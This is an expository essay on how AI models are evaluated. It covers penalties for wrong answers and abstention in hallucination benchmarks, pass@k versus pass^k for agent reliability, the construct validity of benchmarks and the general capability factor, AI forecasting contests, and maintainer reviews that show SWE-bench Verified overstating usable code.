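| Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 1/7 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | −60 | 40 |

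A is more accurate, with 5 more right answers than B, but it also has 35 more wrong ones. B therefore scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 5/35, or one seventh, of the credit for a right one.

This could mean that A and B know the same things, but A guesses where B abstains. If so, 5 of A's 40 guesses were right, a success rate of one in eight. A penalty of one seventh corresponds to a threshold of one eighth, so guesses with that success rate gain nothing on average.

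Two OpenAI models show the same pattern. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if a wrong answer deducts more than about a twelfth of the points a right answer earns.

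The researchers then told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. The original accuracy scores had ranked o4-mini higher, even though GPT-5-mini knew more, because GPT-5-mini had been less willing to guess.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and his co-authors call a question that includes its own scoring rule an open rubric. They tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA when the questions did not include the scoring rule.

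| | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score if errors cost 1 | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .71 | .61 | .43 | .52 |
| GPT-5 | .49 | .42 | .05 | .28 |
| Grok 4 | .49 | .36 | .02 | .21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .37 | .34 | .07 | .14 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, but it raises every model's score when the test deducts a point for each error. A developer seeking a high accuracy figure would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

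This conflict disappeared with open rubrics. The safeguard helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the researchers used it to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining, which raised Gemini's score from .71 to .73.

The penalty also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 comes last on accuracy but second when a wrong answer loses a point. With the safeguard, it is last on both measures. The researchers used default settings and did not design the experiment to compare models, so the changes in order matter more here than which model came first.

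An open rubric only works well if a model can judge how likely it is to be right. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

### Tests that subtract points

The best-known recent test with a penalty for wrong answers is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and the company converts the average into a net score between −100 and 100. In the instructions, the company tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better.

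At three points in the past year or so, a different model led on accuracy from the one that led on net score.

| | Highest accuracy | That model's net score | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5, 39% (tied with Grok 4) | about −10 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | 20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | 46 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

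The first row comes from Jackson and his co-authors, except that GPT-5's net score is calculated from its accuracy and error figures. The April accuracy figures come from Artificial Analysis, and the April net scores come from *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised set of questions, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

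Deducting points for wrong answers doesn't always change which model leads. Early in 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best net score, 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but it had enough correct answers to make up for the lost points.

The latest result depends on the size of the penalty for wrong answers. Judging by their scores, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right and about 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini therefore leads only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than roughly half the credit for a right one. Jackson and his co-authors have considered cutting the penalty to half a point, which would leave the two models nearly tied, at about 57 for Claude and 56 for Gemini.

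They considered the change because a model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. But even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. This rate is a poor guide on its own. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Model B's rate is 5/45, or 11%. If B learned the answers to 20 of the questions it now skips, its rate would rise to 5/25, or 20%.

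Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.67%.

### How much these tests count

Penalties for wrong answers still have little weight in the figures that most people see. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in its main index of model ability, and avoiding hallucinations 5%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* lists four current benchmarks that don't reward abstaining.

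Artificial Analysis now lets models decline to answer multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test. Its version of a legal test gives no credit to work that contains a serious hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This is stricter than before, but a brief that cites an invented case still scores no lower than a blank submission.

Developers report errors and abstentions inconsistently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document describing the model's tests and risks, gives abstention rates for SimpleQA. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* quotes abstention rates of 52% for a small GPT-5 model and 1% for o4-mini. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score with a one-point penalty, while Google's announcement of Gemini 3 used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure. OpenAI, which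 created SimpleQA, did not intend the test to be used that way. Its *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as giving as many right answers as possible while minimising wrong ones.

### One success in 20, or 20 out of 20

Agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps, using software as they go. An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. They then have to decide how to count the results. One common measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. Another, pass^k, is the chance of success on every try. For a task that an agent completes with probability *p* each time:

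- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^k = *p*^*k*

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that successfully rebooks a flight 70% of the time. In three tries, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times.

These formulas apply to one task at a time, and an average over many tasks can hide large differences between them. An agent that always completes 70% of its tasks and never completes the others also has an average of 70%, but it scores 70% on both measures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent completes every time, sometimes or never.

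Models can rank differently depending on the measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. Kimi-K3 completed the most tasks at least once (93.89%), but it completed only 17.60% in all 20 runs, a measure called pass^20. Claude Opus 5 led on pass^20 with 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success per run (58.31%) but second on pass^20 (46.89%).

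Those pass^20 figures are somewhat high, because they are estimated from each task's success rate. A task that an agent completed 19 times out of 20 contributes .95^20, or .36 of a success. GPT-5.2 had a pass^20 of 11.75% but completed only 44 tasks, or 8.7%, on all 20 runs.

A small gap between the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in three tries and the share it completes every time doesn't prove that the agent is reliable. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash had no gap on one group of 18 tasks because it failed all of them on every try. On another group of 48, the two shares were 54.2% and 31.2%.

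When tasks are scored on a scale, the ranking also depends on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) set it at .75 and ranked agents by how often they passed a task in all three tries. Moving the mark to .70 or .80 barely changed the order. At .90, the correlation with the original ranking fell to .74, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The right measure depends on how much harm a failure does. If a computer can check the results, as with a formal mathematical proof, one success in 20 attempts may be enough, and the 19 failures waste only computing time. If an agent works unsupervised and a single mistake ruins the whole job, pass^k better reflects the outcome. If each success brings the same benefit and each failure does the same harm, only the average success rate matters. Consistency is still useful then, because if an agent always fails the same tasks, its owner can learn not to assign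 them.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what an agent can do after training, though a high score may suggest that more training could turn occasional successes into regular ones. Many papers don't report enough for readers to compare these measures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that related work often reports only the success rate on a first attempt, and too often from a single run.

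### Who decides what an error costs?

The main objection to borrowing baseball's method is that AI has many uses, and no single set of rules determines how much harm a wrong answer does. In baseball, the three-out rule let analysts calculate from game records how many runs a team loses with each out. The harm from a language model's wrong answer depends on how the answer is used. A made-up meaning for an acronym may waste a minute, while a made-up load limit for an elevator could kill someone.

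The contrast is a little less sharp than this suggests, because the number of runs a team loses by making an out also varies with the runners on base and the outs already made. Averaging works in baseball because all teams play the same game and meet each situation at similar rates. A law firm and a game studio ask a model different questions, so an average over both would suit neither.

One reply is to set the penalty for wrong answers separately for each use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for assistants that answer questions from an organization's own documents. A wrong answer loses four points, so an assistant should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. The companies supplying the assistants did not know the rule, so the test measured how their products normally behave. An open rubric, which tells the model the penalty, measures whether the model can adapt to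 it. Kalai and his co-authors concede that real users rarely state a penalty.

This makes the assumption about how bad a wrong answer is explicit, but doesn't show that it is correct. The four points are a judgment about what such an assistant should do. Lindsey got his values by recording what happened after each event, and the equivalent here would be to record what wrong answers led to in a particular workplace. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and his co-authors considered penalties based on real harm impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users.

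These scoring rules don't penalize abstentions, but somebody still has to find the answer, and a model that declines too often isn't much use. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini declined almost half the questions. If each abstention loses a quarter of a point, Model B overtakes Model A only when a wrong answer loses more than three sevenths of a point, instead of one seventh. If an abstention is as bad as a wrong answer, Model A always scores higher. Plain accuracy is therefore the right rule for some uses, such as suggesting ideas that a person will check anyway.

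A buyer often doesn't need to know exactly how much harm a wrong answer does. Nearly all hospitals would put the harm from a wrong answer about a drug dose at no less than a seventh of the benefit from a right one, so they should prefer B to A unless abstentions also do considerable harm. The choice between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon needs a better estimate, because it depends on whether the harm from a wrong answer is more or less than about half the benefit from a right one. Buyers can make these comparisons themselves if developers publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but not from an accuracy score alone.

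## Whether AI benchmark scores track the capability they name

Analysts could check batting average against the runs that teams scored. No such count exists for reasoning or mathematical ability, so a test can have a sensible scoring rule and still measure something other than the capability in its name. Psychologists, who have the same problem with intelligence and personality, collect several kinds of indirect evidence, and AI researchers have begun to do the same.

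### Four kinds of validity

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's questions cover the capability it names. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Criterion validity is how well a test score predicts an outcome outside the test. Suppose a company picks a model to fill in tax forms because the model has a high reasoning score. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that someone must first check whether models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better. Comparing batting average with runs was a check of this kind.

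A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same or a related capability. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. If both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other.

Discriminant validity requires that a score not depend on abilities unrelated to the one being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured data format such as JSON. A model that reasons correctly but gets the format wrong loses points, so a reasoning score from such a test partly measures formatting ability.

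### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a list of questions about the capability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

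| What the papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the capability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

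Nearly half of the definitions were of concepts that experts define differently, such as harmlessness. One paper in eight drew its questions only from data that was easy to get.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark developers should define the capability, test only that capability, choose representative questions and admit the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check for contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data, and use statistics to compare models. They should study the errors models make and explain why the score supports the claim about the capability.

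They apply this list to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination.

The review is good evidence about how researchers justify benchmarks, but weaker evidence about whether the scores are misleading. A test can track a capability well even if its creators never defended it. Some of the judgments were also hard to make. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference.

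### One number behind most scores

A correlation between two tests is weak evidence of convergent validity, because strong models do better than weak ones on nearly everything. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly.

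Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each model's ability with a single number. They gave model *m* a capability *C*, and gave benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which depends on how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. The predicted score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 88%.

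Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covered only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The average r-squared between predicted and actual scores was .71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and .81 for those with more than 40. That is a close fit for one number per model, but matching scores that went into the fit is easier than predicting new ones.

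The single capability number also predicted a measure that was not used to fit it, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The capability number predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an r-squared of .85, compared with a median of .62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, did worse than guessing the average.

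This makes agreement between tests weak evidence that they measure the same specific thing. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of .79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and .68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Its method note gives the two figures the other way round, which, if correct, would further weaken the case for separate capabilities.) So a correlation of .7 between a new reasoning test and an established one is little evidence that the new test measures reasoning in particular, because a coding test would probably correlate with the established test almost as well.

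Part of the agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Rankings are more likely to differ between benchmarks when they cover only models from the past few months. Pooling a century of baseball seasons had a similar effect on batting average's correlation with runs.

### What the general factor might be

A general factor in the scores doesn't show that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds, which would produce roughly the same table of benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it brings gains everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all.

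To look for a difference, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, and the second captures the most of what remains. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight. The second, which was only borderline significant, favored models that were good at using computers to carry out tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It got the name "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

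Anthropic was known to be concentrating on coding, so this looks like a developer improving what it worked on and little else. Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak partly because many scores were missing and the analysis filled each gap with an average from the most similar models, which probably makes the general factor look stronger than it is.

Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models tested and to collections of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

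### Networks of expected relations

Freiesleben thinks researchers should decide which correlations to expect before they build a benchmark. The idea comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who in 1955 described a "nomological network" of testable relations between theoretical abilities and things people can observe. In this view, the meaning of "reasoning" depends on these relations, including which tasks it helps with and which other abilities accompany it.

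Freiesleben's procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the network. For reasoning, it might include tasks such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, a positive relation to working memory, and no relation to emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check its content and criterion validity. Check also that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and see whether its correlations match the network.
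4. Where they don't match, revise either the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. Under Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study models' internals have found mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but none for anything as broad as reasoning. A supporter of Borsboom could reply that we should stop attributing such capabilities to models. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people predict what a model will do.

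In the other account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, researchers judge whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. This requires no assumption about what exists inside a model. Freiesleben objects that the account gives researchers little help in working out what reasoning is. But Kane also thought that claims about theoretical abilities typically need a network, so he and Freiesleben disagree less than it seems.

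Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-tested theory of human abilities that places a general factor above broad capabilities and narrow tasks. He acknowledges that language models may not share this structure. If the data contradict the relationships this theory predicts, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. That is reasonable as long as benchmarks are often poorly made, but it makes a wrong theory hard to reject.

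Because of the general factor, scores on almost any two AI tests are positively correlated. A network that predicts a positive correlation between reasoning and working memory would therefore almost always pass, and one that predicts no correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence would almost always fail. A stricter network would predict which scores still correlate among models of equal general strength.

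### Removing general strength

In baseball, the residual test showed that batting average added little to a prediction of runs from OBP and SLG. The same test could show whether a coding benchmark measures coding in particular. It needs three figures for each model: its score on the coding benchmark (*B*), a general score calculated from other benchmarks (*G*), and its success at real coding work (*Y*). The general score must leave out the coding benchmark, or the test would subtract part of the effect it is meant to detect.

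If *r* is the correlation between two of these figures, the correlation between *B* and *Y* once *G* is held constant is:

(*r*<sub>BY</sub> − *r*<sub>BG</sub> × *r*<sub>GY</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>BG</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>GY</sub>²))

Suppose the general score correlates with the coding benchmark at .90 and with real coding work at .85. The table shows, for three invented cases, how much the benchmark adds to the general score in predicting real coding work.

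| Benchmark's correlation with real work | Correlation with *G* held constant | Share of remaining variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| .80 | .15 | 2% |
| .85 | .37 | 14% |
| .90 | .59 | 35% |

All three benchmarks would look valid based on the first column alone. But a buyer who already had the general score would learn almost nothing from the first benchmark and a good deal from the third.

The test needs about 170 models to tell a remaining correlation of .15 from zero. With 30, a correlation that size could easily be chance. Models from one developer tend to resemble each other, which raises the number needed. A benchmark can also pass the test without tracking the capability it names. If the general score is a noisy measure of general strength, a coding benchmark may improve the prediction simply because it is another measure of general strength.

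No known study uses real work as the outcome. Several studies have done the part of the test that needs only benchmark scores, which is to check whether scores on different benchmarks still correlate after controlling for models' general ability.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this with 19 models and five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval (writing code), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge). The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removed it, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −.24.

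That average correlation between the remainders would be about −1/4 whatever the tests measure. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one test has to be below zero on others.

The differences between pairs are more informative. MATH still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond (.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated negatively (−.80). Krakauer interprets this as one group of tests for reasoning and another for carrying out procedures. If that is right, neither group matches the label "mathematics," since the two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, are in different groups.

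However, difficulty could produce the same grouping. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier tests, and strong models' scores cluster near the top. MATH and GPQA Diamond still separate strong models but separate weak ones less well. Two tests may therefore group together because they are about equally hard, even if they require different skills. Nineteen models are too few to rule this out.

Krakauer also removed the effect of release date instead of the first component. The trend over time accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Krakauer then correlated how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. All ten correlations were still positive, averaging .71, and the first component held 77% of the remaining variation. So newer models being better doesn't fully explain the general factor.

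Ho and colleagues looked instead at where individual models' scores differed from predictions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images as well as text. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers aimed at different things. It also suggests that these two benchmarks measure something beyond general strength, though that could be skill at the particular test.

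### Predicting a test from other tests

If researchers have identified real capabilities, they should be able to predict scores on a test they left out of the analysis. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried this with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. The questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that early language models did poorly on. The tasks range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects.

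The average correlation between scores on any two of the 19 sets was .64. When Kearns removed the part of the scores that could be predicted from a model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the average fell to .48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement but not most of it. General strength may still account for a good deal of the remaining correlation, because two models of the same size can be trained very differently.

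Kearns then combined two existing approaches in a "structured capabilities model". Psychologists' factor models allow for quirks and errors specific to each test but leave out the AI model's size. AI researchers' scaling laws predict performance from size without allowing for those errors. In Kearns's model, size influences five underlying capabilities, which then influence the scores, and each test can still have its own error. Much like Ho and colleagues, Kearns also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability grows.

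A standard factor model found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests share. In the structured model, which adds an S-shaped curve and information about size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size. But a version with the curve and no information about size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than size, seems to have split the dominant factor. This supports the suspicion that some apparent factors come from differences in difficulty.

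To test prediction, Kearns left out one set of questions at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the models in the bottom 80% on the missing set to estimate how much each capability mattered for it, and predicted the scores of the top 20% from that. Kearns compared these predictions with those from a scaling-law method that summarizes the other scores by principal components, and with predictions from model size alone.

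| Method | Average squared error | Sets predicted better than by size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 19 of 19 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 19 of 19 |
| Size alone | 3.561 | – |

Scores on other tests clearly help predict a new score. The evidence that the structured model predicts better than principal components is weak. The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 sets, which could easily be chance, and the difference in average error was not significant (p = .64). About 70% of that difference came from one set, on working out the order of events.

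The unseen tests were also fairly similar to the rest. All 19 sets come from the same collection and use multiple choice, and Kearns notes that many of the tasks are contrived. Good predictions on these tests don't show that the five capabilities would predict success at writing a report or advising a customer.

### From small training runs to large ones

Training a large model is expensive, so developers test different training data on small models and hope that the best choice will also be best at full size. For this they need a measure that works on models too weak to get many answers right.

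In 2025 Magnusson and colleagues published *DataDecide*, a set of experiments to find out which measures work. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on 25 collections of text and compared every pair of collections. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which collection in a pair was better for the billion-parameter models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better with the same amount of computation.

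The choice of measure mattered a great deal. Accuracy gives a small model no credit for coming close to a right answer, so a measure based on the probability the model assigns to that answer shows improvement earlier. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of the comparisons on several benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, using 0.01% of the computing power of the full-size runs.

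*Signal and Noise*, which Heineman and colleagues also published in 2025, helps explain why some benchmarks are better for this than others. Signal is how far a benchmark separates good models from bad ones, and noise is how much a model's score varies between training steps. Across 30 benchmarks and 375 models, small experiments led to more reliable decisions when the benchmark had a higher ratio of signal to noise. Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark and averaging scores from several points late in training both helped.

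These studies run a criterion test and report how often it succeeds, but the criterion is the large model's score on a benchmark. If HumanEval were a bad measure of programming ability, a small experiment that predicted HumanEval scores perfectly would lead developers to confidently choose the wrong training data.

### Forecasts that come true or don't

Forecasting is one of the few capabilities that can be checked against what later happens. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores .09 if the event happens and .49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected score of .21, while claiming certainty has one of .30. Overstating confidence therefore worsens the expected score, whereas guessing can improve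 the score on a test that counts only right answers. Forecasts submitted before anyone knows the answers also avoid contamination.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) scores a team of the top ten bots relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
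|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the latest season was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = .935), but this doesn't prove the two teams are equally good. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have a modest advantage that the contest didn't detect. However, a gap like the one in the first half of 2025 is very unlikely.

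The result also depends on which bots and people are compared. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On a leaderboard of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

A separate contest supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Its human forecasts date from 2024, however, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Metaculus doesn't have this problem, because its professionals and bots forecast the same questions. The two contests used different questions and different human opponents, and both scored forecasts against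 real outcomes, so their agreement is useful evidence.

Even here, what the score means depends on the questions. ForecastBench generates some questions automatically from economic and other data, and a system can do well on these by looking up past values and calculating how often something happens. Other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and involve more one-off events. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the first kind in May 2026, and by July one system, from the company Cassi AI, was slightly ahead on the second. But the markets and platforms publish their own probabilities, so a system could forecast well by copying them, without using much judgment.

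Cassi's entry also searches for news, filters what it finds and combines forecasts from several models. Its score is good evidence of how well the whole system forecasts, but not of how well any one of those models would do alone.

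## Field trials that set benchmark success beside results in use

Anyone can check a forecast by waiting, but checking most other work requires using a model's output and seeing how it turns out, which costs far more than running a benchmark. Researchers have done this most often for programming, where AI developers long relied on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, when announcing new models.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a model

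Open-source software projects keep their code in public repositories, where users report faults as "issues." A programmer who fixes one submits the new code as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as 500 tasks drawn from issues in 12 projects.

The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the issue. The other passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

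The 500 tasks come from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, which had many faulty tests and vague descriptions. Software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the old tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and removed those with problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the new set as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software issues.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

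Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that a project would accept. METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, checked this proxy by having four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 patches by five models (METR, 2026). The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed.

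The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all 47, so their decisions are a noisy measure of quality. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the main code. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points.

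Maintainers gave three kinds of reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches didn't properly solve the issue and some broke other code, problems the tests should have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure.

A benchmark can exaggerate how useful all models are and still rank them correctly. METR's study offers a little evidence on this, because it estimated each model's time horizon at a 50% success rate both from the tests and from the maintainers' decisions.

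| | Time horizon by tests | By maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet leads in both columns, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. The two columns correlate at about .63, which could easily be chance with only five models. METR warns that these horizons are rough because most of the tasks are similar in length. The study is good evidence that the benchmark overstated how much usable code the models wrote, but weak evidence about whether it ranked them wrongly.

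The 24-point gap is nine times its standard error, too large to be plausibly due to chance, though the gap ranged from 18 to 43 points across the three projects. A better explanation is that the models got little help. Each had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems. It tested no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap may be different now.

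### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes flawed tests, answers in the training data and slower gains in scores.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, to look for flawed tests. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't specify. One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation," a name that isn't in the description, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for features that the task didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover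 three.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed.

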